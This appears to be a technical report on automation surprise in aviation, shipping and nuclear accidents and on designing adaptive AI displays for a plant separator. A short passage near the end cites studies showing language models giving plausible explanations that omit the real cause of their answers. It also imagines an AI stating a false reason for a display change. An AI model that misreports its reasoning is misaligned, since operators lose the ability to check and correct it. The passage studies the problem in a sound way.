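In *Automation surprise* (2017), de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported an average of about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state. If those cases are typical, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, fewer than 300 of which would put the aircraft in such a state.

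In the survey, pilots could report only the surprises they noticed. The rate also does not apply to process plants, because an airliner's automation changes mode many times in one flight, while a plant controller may stay in automatic for weeks. An adaptive display that changes several times a shift would give plant operators many more chances to be surprised.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used field data to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first treats a surprise as a failure of an individual's thinking, measured against what the person should have known. The second treats it as part of how people and equipment together make sense of an unclear situation. The data fitted the second well, which is a reason to look at what the equipment showed people as well as what they missed.

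### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

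A central screen on the A330 automatically lists faults and, for most of them, the actions to take. The flight computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but no message about this appeared on the screen. The pilots saw only the consequences, in a list that changed quickly as new messages arrived. One message gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum.

The flight director also changed what the pilots saw. It draws two crossed bars in the middle of each pilot's main display, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on the bars follows the selected path. According to BEA's reconstruction, the bars disappeared when the speed data became unreliable and came back whenever the computers had the data they required. They came back automatically, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button.

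| Time | What the bars guided the pilots to do |
|---|---|
| Before 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

The display showed no bars between these periods. Only a small label showed that their target had changed, and neither pilot read it aloud. The aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute at the start of the period in the third row, so the flight director seems to have taken the unintended climb as its target.

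The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. Then it stopped, although the stall was getting worse. By design, the system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there was no warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose back up and the warning stopped.

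Nobody can be sure what the crew believed. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, because of the noise, the vibration and the message about maximum speed. The bars may have made the stall warning less credible, since they directed the pilots to raise the nose while it sounded. Their return probably also made them more convincing, because pilots would assume that bars on the screen were valid. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either.

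The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died. BEA says the behaviour of the bars "probably played a role", but it also lists many other causes, including a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, the shock of the disconnection and the breakdown of teamwork.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD.

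In HOLD, the thrust levers stay where the pilot puts them, and nothing controls the speed automatically. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added the mode to give pilots more flexibility. In older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily.

The 777 shows the autothrottle's mode as a word at the top of each pilot's main display, with a box around it for the first ten seconds. The word, "HOLD", was correct, but a busy pilot could easily take it to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The actual airspeed was on the same display.

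According to NTSB slides, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors are off. Turning off one more switch would have restored speed control, but the crew never had both flight directors off at the same time. Whether the automation was controlling the speed therefore depended partly on the other pilot's switch, and Boeing's manuals did not mention switching the flight directors off and on to return the autothrottle to speed mode.

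Asiana said its pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land, KQED reported. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the autothrottle change to HOLD. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, so that number alone would have been reassuring. But the thrust levers were at idle and the speed was still dropping. As the descent steepened, the instructor said only "sink rate", according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

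The crew noticed at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The parties disagreed about how much the design was to blame. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even after the pilot's action, and American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed as the main causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing and Asiana had explained inadequately, as a contributing factor. That seems fair. Pilots must watch their speed on approach whatever the autothrottle is doing, but three pilots missed the same word, so it was probably not enough of a warning.

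### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS unit then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

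The unit chirped for one second, like a wristwatch. Its small screen, in the chart room behind the bridge console, then showed "DR" and "SOL" for the rest of the voyage. The installer could have connected a loud external alarm but did not. The unit also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Nothing on the main display showed that the source of the position had changed, and it kept showing the ship on its planned track.

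The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS unit was dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log. Both were wrong, but they agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers believed they were on course. They knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but earlier GPS failures had usually made the map jump and set off the position alarm. They had come to rely on that alarm instead of checking the GPS unit. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the plots were not an independent check. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working, but nobody properly compared its positions with those from the GPS.

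The ship drifted 17 nautical miles off course in about 34 hours. On the last evening, the chief officer detected a buoy on radar about where the display showed one should be, but it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain it had been seen. Lookouts reported red lights on shore and then blue and white water ahead, and the officer did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 p.m. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

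These were serious lapses in seamanship, as the NTSB says, but it also calls the map's picture of the ship's position "very salient and seemingly accurate". The system had been on the ship for about three years and had proved highly reliable, although the second officer had joined only six weeks before the grounding.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the only one of the four that happened at a process plant. On 28 March, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically to let steam out. The reactor shut down within seconds. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open.

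A lamp on the control panel went out when the system sent that signal. The lamp showed the command to the valve, not the valve's position, and no instrument on the panel showed the position directly.

The operators believed that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the heat did not seem unusual. They also judged the amount of cooling water indirectly, from the level in one tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators thought there was too much water and made the situation worse by cutting back the emergency supply. More than a hundred alarms were distracting them at the time.

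Somebody closed a backup valve about two hours and 20 minutes after the accident began. By then the core had lost much of its cooling water, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny, which reported that October, blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the control room's design as well as the operators' actions.

### Signs that were true of something else

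In each accident, the misleading sign was correct about something narrower than people took it to mean.

| Accident | What people saw | What it actually meant | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Guidance bars back on the display | The computers could calculate guidance again | The stall warning, then the falling altitude |
| Asiana 214 | Autothrottle on, in HOLD | The thrust levers would stay where the pilot put them | The falling airspeed |
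| Royal Majesty | Ship on its planned track | The estimated position was on the track | Loran-C, a missing buoy and lights on shore |
| Three Mile Island | Valve lamp out | The system had told the valve to close | The hot pipe beyond the valve |

The last column shows that better information was available in each accident. It took more effort to find or interpret than the sign people relied on, and they had no strong reason to look for it. When a display has the kind of ambiguity that formal methods are used to find, people tend to assume the usual meaning.

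The cases differ in which of Mauro's causes mattered most. Asiana's pilots were shown the word HOLD but did not understand the autothrottle well enough. The Royal Majesty's officers understood "DR", but the display they used did not show it. At Three Mile Island, the panel did not show the valve's position at all. The pilots of Air France 447 lacked information about the speeds and also had a poor understanding of the flight-control mode.

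The accidents also differ in how much the display changed. On Air France 447, it changed many times in a minute without the pilots requesting it. On the Royal Majesty, the main display should have changed and didn't. The lamp at Three Mile Island worked the same way every day, which shows that a fixed display can mislead people too.

### What carries over to an adaptive display

None of these systems used AI, and none rearranged a screen to suit its user. The cases therefore reveal nothing about how much time operators lose when a reading moves. Four of the mechanisms could easily recur on an adaptive display, though, and the separator shows how:

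- An AI guidance panel disappears when the data are poor and comes back when they improve. The operator takes its return as a sign that the advice is sound, as pilots may have done with the flight-director bars.
- The AI learns what is normal from recent readings. During a slow fault, it starts to treat the faulty condition as normal and bases its advice on it, much as the bars adopted the climb.
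- The AI writes that the level is steady, and the trend beside it agrees. Both use the same stuck sensor, so the agreement proves nothing.
- The AI reports that it has closed the outlet valve, when it has only sent the command.

The silent stall warning suggests a related danger in removing highlights from invalid readings. A designer may reasonably do this because false alarms annoy people, but the worst upsets are also the most likely to push sensors outside their normal range. On the separator, a rising level could disappear from view just as it exceeded what the sensor could measure.

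Other features of the accidents apply less well to operating a separator. The pilots of Air France 447 had about four minutes and could not stop the aircraft. Separator operators can often shut the unit down or send someone to look at the vessel. This is an advantage, but a shutdown does not always end the danger. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down almost at once, and the core still needed cooling. A slow process also gives operators more time to become settled in a wrong belief, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

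An AI could make surprises rarer or harder to explain. A program that compared the relief valve's lamp with the pipe's temperature might have detected the contradiction at Three Mile Island in minutes. But all four systems followed fixed rules, which investigators could later reconstruct and trainers could teach. With a learned model, the crew and investigators might be unable to work out why the display changed when it did.

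### The problem of hindsight

These four cases may prove very little, because each was chosen for ending badly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing how a story ended makes people think the ending was more predictable. Anyone who knows that the valve was open will find the hot pipe an obvious clue, but the operators had to pick it out from everything else that was happening.

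To guard against this, BEA asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. Nine Air France crews had reported unreliable airspeeds on similar aircraft between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline later found six more incidents in its flight data. None of the 15 flights crashed. In the earlier events that BEA studied, the flight-director bars also disappeared and came back automatically, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The display flaw and the reaction to the warning were therefore both common, but neither was usually enough to cause an accident. The main difference on Air France 447 was that the pilot pulled the nose up and kept it there.

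In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators were also confused at first, but they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. The reactor was running at low power, which gave them much more room for error.

The second part of the objection is harder to answer. When an automatic display change helps, there is usually no accident and so no investigation. The A330's fault list, for example, failed the crew of Air France 447, but crews learn to consult it because it brings up useful instructions for most faults. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, made the same point about automation in general when presenting the Asiana findings. He said the crew had relied on it too much but that it "has made aviation safer",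 according to Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014).

Experiments can record successes as well as failures. O'Hara and Higgins found in their review that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped people notice and recover from automation failures. Most of those studies did not adapt the display, so they only partly fill the gap.

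The accidents are therefore good evidence that certain designs can mislead competent people, but not of how often this happens or whether adaptive displays do more harm than good. A plant could collect better evidence by logging every automatic display change, including the helpful and uneventful ones, and what the operators did next.

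## Showing the operator what the automation and the display are doing

When the GPS unit on the Royal Majesty lost the satellite signal, it showed this only as two short codes on a small screen behind the bridge console. An adaptive system has more to show, because the display changes as well as the automation. Operators need to see both kinds of change on the display they are already using, in a form they can read at a glance.

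### Knowing which configuration is active

O'Hara and Higgins treat configuration awareness as a separate requirement for adaptive systems. In the research they review, a configuration is mainly a division of work, so changing it changes the operator's duties. An operator who misses the change keeps performing the old duties. They warn that this can lead to "a new type of error" resembling a mode error.

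Losing configuration awareness can lead to a wrong action, as other mode errors do, but it can also leave a job undone. Suppose an AI takes over the separator's level setpoint during a surge from the wells and hands it back afterwards. If the operator misses the handover, nobody is adjusting the setpoint.

O'Hara and Higgins borrow a classification from Silva and Hansman (2015), who studied how airline crews lose track of the modes of flight management systems. The separator examples here are invented.

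| What goes wrong | Example on the separator | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes, but the operator's belief does not. | The AI hands back the setpoint, and the operator thinks the AI still has it. | Conspicuous feedback on the screen |
| The operator's belief changes, but the system does not. | The operator asks for the normal layout and looks away before the system refuses. | Training and cross-checks |
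| Both change, in different ways. | The operator expects the start-up layout, and the shutdown layout opens. | Feedback and cross-checks together |

All these remedies depend on what the screen shows, because a cross-check needs something to check against. But showing the mode is not enough by itself. The three pilots of Asiana 214 had the word "HOLD" in front of them, and O'Hara and Higgins also cite research by Mosier and colleagues (2013), who found that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often do not know that one has happened.

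### A status strip for the separator

*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) recommends that operators of any automated system be able to follow the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and know who is responsible for what. It also recommends making the overall status readable at a glance, with more detail on request. With an adaptive display, operators also need to know what is missing from the screen and when the screen will next change.

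A strip along the bottom of the separator's Level 2 display could show all this. In this example, the level passed 60 per cent at 14:32, and the system then copied the level trend into the reserved panel.

| Layout | Since | Why | Hidden | Next change | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISING LEVEL | 14:32 | Level passed 60% | 2 routine messages | NORMAL after 5 min below 56% | Setpoint: operator. Valve: controller. Panel: AI |

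The strip keeps the same place and the same six fields in every layout, and the AI may not move it. A clock time is more useful than "6 minutes ago" because operators can compare it with the trends and with when they last looked. The last field matters most when several systems share the work. In the example, the AI chooses what goes in the panel but cannot control the valve.

A strip like this also limits the rest of the design. If an AI shows or hides each reading independently, there are too many configurations to name usefully. For the first field to be informative, designers have to restrict the display to a handful of layouts that operators can learn.

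The strip can be wrong. The AI monitoring system at the paper mill in Öberg's study sometimes freezes, and a frozen strip would keep showing "RISING LEVEL since 14:32" as if it were current. The software that draws the screen should check the strip every few seconds against what is on the screen, and hatch it, like a stale level bar, when the check fails. The software should not fill the strip from the AI's instructions, because a trend may fail to appear even when the AI has sent the instruction to show it.

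Operators may also stop reading the strip if it shows "NORMAL" for weeks. The 777 draws a box around a new autothrottle mode for ten seconds, and a pilot who looks up later than that misses the box. On the separator display, a changed field could stay marked until the operator clicks it. This is better than a timer, but busy people learn to click marks away without reading them.

### Hidden items, advance notice and the log

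O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment with the Communications Scheduler, the military system that holds back less urgent messages from overloaded soldiers. Participants received up to about eight messages a minute. With the scheduler, they did better on their priority tasks but knew less about the lower-priority information. The researchers accepted that trade-off, but a plant might not, because the separator's steady pressure reading would also have counted as low priority.

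A count of hidden items reminds operators that something is missing. But if the display hides one message just as it restores another, the count stays the same and operators miss the change. The strip should mark any change in the list, even when the total is the same, and let operators open the full list with one click.

Advance notice helps operators who are in the middle of a task. The air traffic controllers who reviewed CODA wanted five or six minutes' warning of a mode change. On the separator, the notice depends on the trigger. If the level is at 58 per cent and rising by one point a minute, operators get two minutes' notice before the layout changes at 60, whereas a trip gives none. But if the level turns back at 59 per cent several times in a shift, the strip will have forecast several changes that never happened, and operators will learn to ignore the field.

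O'Hara and Higgins suggest that when the system automatically retrieves a relevant display, an icon should blink at the bottom of the screen and the operator should decide when to open the display. This avoids interrupting the operator, although an overloaded operator may never click the icon.

Operators need a record of what has changed, because a notice doesn't help someone who was away when it appeared. The best evidence comes from shipping. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested 22 students on a simulated vessel that holds its position with its own thrusters. The students monitored nine readings, then chose one of six responses when an alarm sounded. In half the scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Half the scenarios had arrows marking the readings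 that had risen or fallen significantly.

| | Correct, no arrows | Correct, with arrows | Effort, no arrows | Effort, with arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% | 79 | 67 |
| Not interrupted | 80% | 70% | 50 | 53 |

Students rated their own effort on a scale from 0 to 150. After an interruption, the arrows brought accuracy back almost to the uninterrupted level, but they shortened response time by only about two and a half seconds. Interrupted students still took about nine seconds longer to respond than students who had watched throughout. Without an interruption, the arrows brought no benefit, and the apparent drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

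The arrows marked changes in the ship, not in the layout, and the participants were not professionals. Still, the result suggests that a plant display should show change marks when an operator comes back to a screen. If the layout changes every ten minutes, a 12-hour shift produces 72 log entries, and nobody will read them all during an upset. A short list headed "since you last opened this display" would be far more useful, with the complete log one click away for shift handovers and investigations.

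### Keeping suggestions, alarms and commands apart

Öberg's interviewees were right to worry about mistaking an AI suggestion for an alarm. An alarm means that a reading has crossed a limit, while a suggestion such as "level alarm likely in 8 minutes" is a forecast and may be wrong. The suggestion should have its own place and shape, and carry the words "AI forecast" with the time the system made it. A different colour is not enough, since some operators are colour-blind and a process graphic already uses colour for other things.

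The distinction can become unclear when the AI gathers related information into its panel. If it copies an active alarm there in the panel's own style, the alarm looks like advice. Keeping the alarm's usual appearance wherever it is shown prevents this. The opposite mistake is harder to prevent. Operators who have seen a few poor suggestions may dismiss a correct one because of its label. Operators may also take an empty panel as reassurance when the AI has merely found nothing to suggest.

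The lamp at Three Mile Island shows why operators need to see the measured state beside the commanded one. On the separator's valve faceplate, an operator could spot a stuck valve from "command 71%, measured 50%" but not from "71%" alone. If the valve takes 20 seconds to travel, the two numbers will normally differ for that long after each command, so the faceplate should highlight only a difference that lasts longer than that. An AI agent's messages should likewise distinguish "asked the controller to open the valve" from "valve open".

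Even a measured valve position can be misleading, because the sensor usually follows the stem, which can still move after the part that blocks the flow has broken off. Flow through the pipe is a better check because it depends on what the valve actually does.

Command and measurement can also agree while something else is wrong. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists a distinct type of automation failure in which the automation hides failed components. The separator's level controller does this when it opens the valve wider to make up for falling gas pressure. An operator can spot the fault only by knowing how far open the valve should be.

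### Drawing the physics on the screen

Ecological interface design shows operators how the plant works. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 for people who control complex equipment. Designers analyse the plant at several levels, from its purpose and the physical laws it obeys down to individual valves and pumps. They then draw the relationships between readings as shapes, so that a broken relationship visibly distorts the shape. Physical laws still hold during faults that the designers didn't foresee, so in principle the display can help operators handle those faults too.

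One such law is the square-root rule for flow through the separator's outlet valve, which can be written as

q = C · u · √(p − p₂)

where u is the valve opening, p the pressure in the vessel, p₂ the pressure beyond the valve, and C a constant for the valve. Suppose the valve is normally 50 per cent open, with 10 bar in the vessel and 2 bar beyond it. To pass the same flow at another pressure, it has to open to

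u = 50 · √(8 / (p − 2))

| Vessel pressure | Opening needed for the same flow |
|---|---|
| 10 bar | 50% |
| 6 bar | 71% |
| 5 bar (pressure alarm) | 82% |
| 4 bar | 100% |

Below 4 bar the valve is fully open and the level starts to rise, whatever the controller does. An ecological display could draw the relationship between gas pressure and valve opening as a curve, with a dot for the valve's present state. When gas pressure falls, the dot slides along the curve towards the fully open end. When the wells deliver more liquid at normal pressure, the dot moves straight up off the curve. On an ordinary screen, the level bar stays at 50 per cent in both cases.

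A second law can expose a stuck level sensor. Liquid that enters the separator and does not leave must raise the level. If each percentage point of level holds half a cubic metre and inflow exceeds outflow by 15 cubic metres an hour, the level should climb half a point a minute. A flat reading then means the level sensor or one of the flow meters is wrong. An operator who can see both flows beside the level can check an AI's statement that the level is steady.

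This requires measurements that many plants lack. The mixture of oil, gas and water from a well is hard to meter, so the inflow may be only an estimate. Operators also have to learn what the shapes mean, which they can do only if the axes stay fixed. If an AI rescaled the valve curve to make better use of the space, the shapes operators had learned would no longer mean the same thing.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on a full nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway. Six licensed two-person crews took part, all from a plant identical to the simulated one. The results come from six operators because the new displays covered only the turbine side. These operators worked with three sets of displays: computer versions of their plant's old wall panels, an improved version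 with small trend graphs, and the ecological displays.

Each crew went through six scenarios, and procedures covered the faults in only three of them. A process expert watched and awarded up to three points for each action that specialists had listed in advance. The ecological displays had a marked advantage in the minutes before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. Elsewhere the differences were negligible. In theory, the displays should also have helped operators deal with an unfamiliar fault after the alarm, but they did not.

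In 2008, Burns and colleagues published the situation awareness results from the same experiment. The ecological displays improved awareness on two measures in the scenarios without procedures, again mainly before the first alarm. In other conditions, operators with these displays occasionally did worse on one measure or the other.

Six operators are very few, and the expert scored them live, so could presumably see which display was in use. But the operators had only about seven hours' training on the new displays, compared with years of work in a plant whose panels resembled the old ones. The advantage also appeared where an adaptive display is weakest, in unfamiliar faults. Unlike an AI that has learned mostly from normal days, a fixed drawing of the physics does not depend on earlier examples of the fault. Lau and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Jamieson in a petrochemical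 simulator, a setting closer to the separator, which supported many of the laboratory findings.

### Experiments on transparent automation

Ecological displays show what the process is doing, while transparency concerns the automation. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Human factors researchers call a system transparent if people can see into it, but network and telecommunications engineers use the word for a system that works so smoothly that people see through it and forget it is there. Skraaning and colleagues describe the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as transparent in the engineers' sense. The software could push the aircraft's nose down, and its developers deliberately left it in the background.

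The most relevant tests of automation transparency also took place at Halden. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews on full nuclear simulators. The first two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers and protective interlocks. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component on the process display, added detailed displays for individual controllers and programs, and announced some events aloud.

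According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), crews in these experiments responded faster to upsets with transparency, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed. In the first experiment, the messages reported only what had failed.

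The third experiment tested something closer to an AI agent: automation that carried out the procedures for starting a cold reactor while the crew supervised. Two extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, and the agent's past and planned actions. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. With them, the crews detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

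This result is a warning for anyone planning to add a screen full of AI activity to a control room. It doesn't show what went wrong, because the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place where the information appeared. The separator strip sits on the process display, as the information did in the successful experiments, but it describes a system more like the agent in the unsuccessful one, so the strip would have to be tested.

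Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in all, which they selected from 1,714 search results. Nine were military, and the Halden paper was the only nuclear one. The benefits depended on what people had to do:

- In six studies, people judged proposals from the system. They generally accepted more of the good ones and rejected more of the bad ones, with no increase in workload.
- In five, people supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary. Most of these showed some benefit, with the third Halden experiment as the main exception.
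- In six, people only watched. The results were mixed, and few of these studies measured performance at all.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other members of the public. Four used suitable experts, but two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts on driving. So the review gives cautious support for transparency, but very little of the evidence comes from people who run plants.

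About half the studies used the same model, which divides transparency into three levels: what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to treat the model as validated. Researchers who used it put different information at the same level, and performance did not rise steadily as they added levels. Designers therefore can't assume that a fuller explanation is better.

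Newer work has not changed these conclusions much. In an experiment with 34 ship navigators in van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, still describe transparency as a potential remedy for the sudden jump in workload when automation does something its operator cannot understand. At Halden, Skraaning reports a move to experiments with single operators on a simulated small reactor, in which automation masks process faults or keeps pursuing its goals without detecting them. The results would be directly relevant to the separator.

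### Showing the system's guess about the operator

An adaptive display also acts on assumptions about the operator. Operators can usually check the separator's level themselves, but they can't see that the AI has classified them as busy with another unit.

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental assistant for US military helicopter crews, displayed such assumptions to the crew. O'Hara and Higgins describe how Miller and Funk (2001) first studied crews at work and found that they spent about a third of their time talking about the work itself, such as their plans and who was doing what. Miller and Funk gave the assistant a small display to communicate the same kind of information. Its four buttons showed the assistant's assessment of the overall mission and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the assistant itself. If the display showed that the crew was attacking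 when they were trying to escape, they could correct it.

Eight pilots in four crews flew realistic missions in a high-fidelity simulator, half with the display and half without. Most rated the display "Of Considerable Use" or "Extremely Useful", and they reported a lower workload when using it. They did not think they had performed better overall. These are opinions from eight people, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of seeing the assistant's guess from the benefit of being able to correct it.

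The idea is still worth copying, because it is easy to add and deals with a fault that process information cannot reveal. The separator strip could include "Assumed task: clearing high level", and a click would let the operator choose another task. The system would then have to drop its guess. One of Miller and Funk's rules for an adaptive system that has made a mistake is to "let the human tell you, and then get out of the way". If operators have to correct the same guess several times a shift, the feature has become another interface management task, and the designers should remove the guess.

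### Too much to read, and reasons that may be false

Reading all this information takes attention away from the plant. In the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency rarely raised workload. One of the two exceptions found that people looked at the display for longer at a time, and the other attributed the increase to extra reading. But most participants had only one system to watch. A plant operator typically has about a dozen Level 2 displays, and with a six-field strip on each, that makes about 72 fields, more than anyone will monitor. The Level 1 overview could show a single line, such as "2 of 12 displays not in NORMAL", and the operator could open the display concerned to see the rest.

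A language model's explanation may sound plausible without giving the real reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so those percentages are out of date, and a plant would have to test the model it meant to use. An operator could not detect such an error by reading the explanation carefully. For example,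 the AI might open the pressure trend because a colleague had recently clicked on it, but write that it did so because the valve was unusually far open, which would sound sensible.

The "Why" field should therefore not come from a language model. When a fixed rule changes the layout, the software can copy the rule and the reading that triggered it into the strip. A learned model has no such rule, so when it changes the layout, the strip should read "Chosen by model" and list the readings the model received. This is less satisfying than an explanation, but it is true. A language model can still comment on the process in the reserved panel, where operators can compare its comments with the trends beside them.

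## Alarms and procedures that adapt to the situation

Alarm lists and operating procedures adapted to the plant long before control rooms used AI. Many alarm systems silence alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, and some computer-based procedures use live readings to choose the next step. Most of these systems follow fixed rules. AI guidance now builds on computer-based procedures, and experiments have begun to show how operators use it and what happens when an aid is wrong.

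### One trip, eleven alarms

In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read alarms at that rate, let alone decide what to do about them. Many of the alarms in such a flood are correct, but they result from something the operators already know about.

Suppose the separator's level reaches 85 per cent and the safety system trips the unit. The system closes the valves at the inlet and both outlets and stops the pump that sends the liquid onward. Eleven new alarms sound within a minute, enough to count as an alarm flood.

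| Seconds after the trip | New alarms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separator tripped on high level | 1 |
| 3 to 10 | Low flow at the inlet, the liquid outlet and the gas outlet | 3 |
| 5 to 15 | Pump stopped; low pressure and low flow after the pump | 3 |
| 15 to 60 | Low flow through the heater; heater off; low flow into the next vessel; level far from its setpoint | 4 |

Only the alarm in the top row is news. The other ten follow from it, and none of them calls for any action.

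Three documents guide plants on this problem. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is the international standard that followed it in 2014. In all three, an alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from the operator.

Under the standards, a plant should review its alarms one by one, a process called rationalisation, before it silences any of them. For each alarm, a team of engineers and operators writes down the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. If the separator's level rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has 15 minutes between the alarm at 70 per cent and the trip at 85. The team uses the consequence and the time available to set the alarm's priority. A signal that needs no response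 from the operator should not be an alarm.

The pump alarm passes this test while the separator is running, because the operator should start the spare pump. It fails after a trip, because the pump is supposed to be off. The alarm should therefore depend on the state of the plant, so that it can sound while the separator is running but not during a shutdown.

### Suppressing alarms by plant state

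A scheme for the separator could work in four steps:

1. **Recognise the state.** When the safety system sends its trip signal, the alarm system classes the separator as shut down.
2. **Suppress the expected alarms.** The ten consequential alarms stay silent. Engineers chose them in advance, and the list never includes the high-level alarm or the fire and gas alarms.
3. **Reverse some alarms.** While the separator is running, low inflow is abnormal. Thirty seconds after a trip, any inflow is abnormal, so the system sounds an alarm if liquid is still coming in.
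4. **Restore the alarms.** When the operator restarts the separator, each alarm returns as soon as its reading has recovered, or after ten minutes at the latest.

The third step is easy to leave out but important. Suppose the inlet valve sticks open during the trip. Without suppression, the operator gets ten alarms instead of eleven, and the only clue in the list is the missing low-inflow alarm, which hardly anyone would notice. A scheme that only silences alarms removes even that clue. With the reversed alarm, the operator sees two lines, one for the trip and one for the continuing inflow, which he or she needs to know about.

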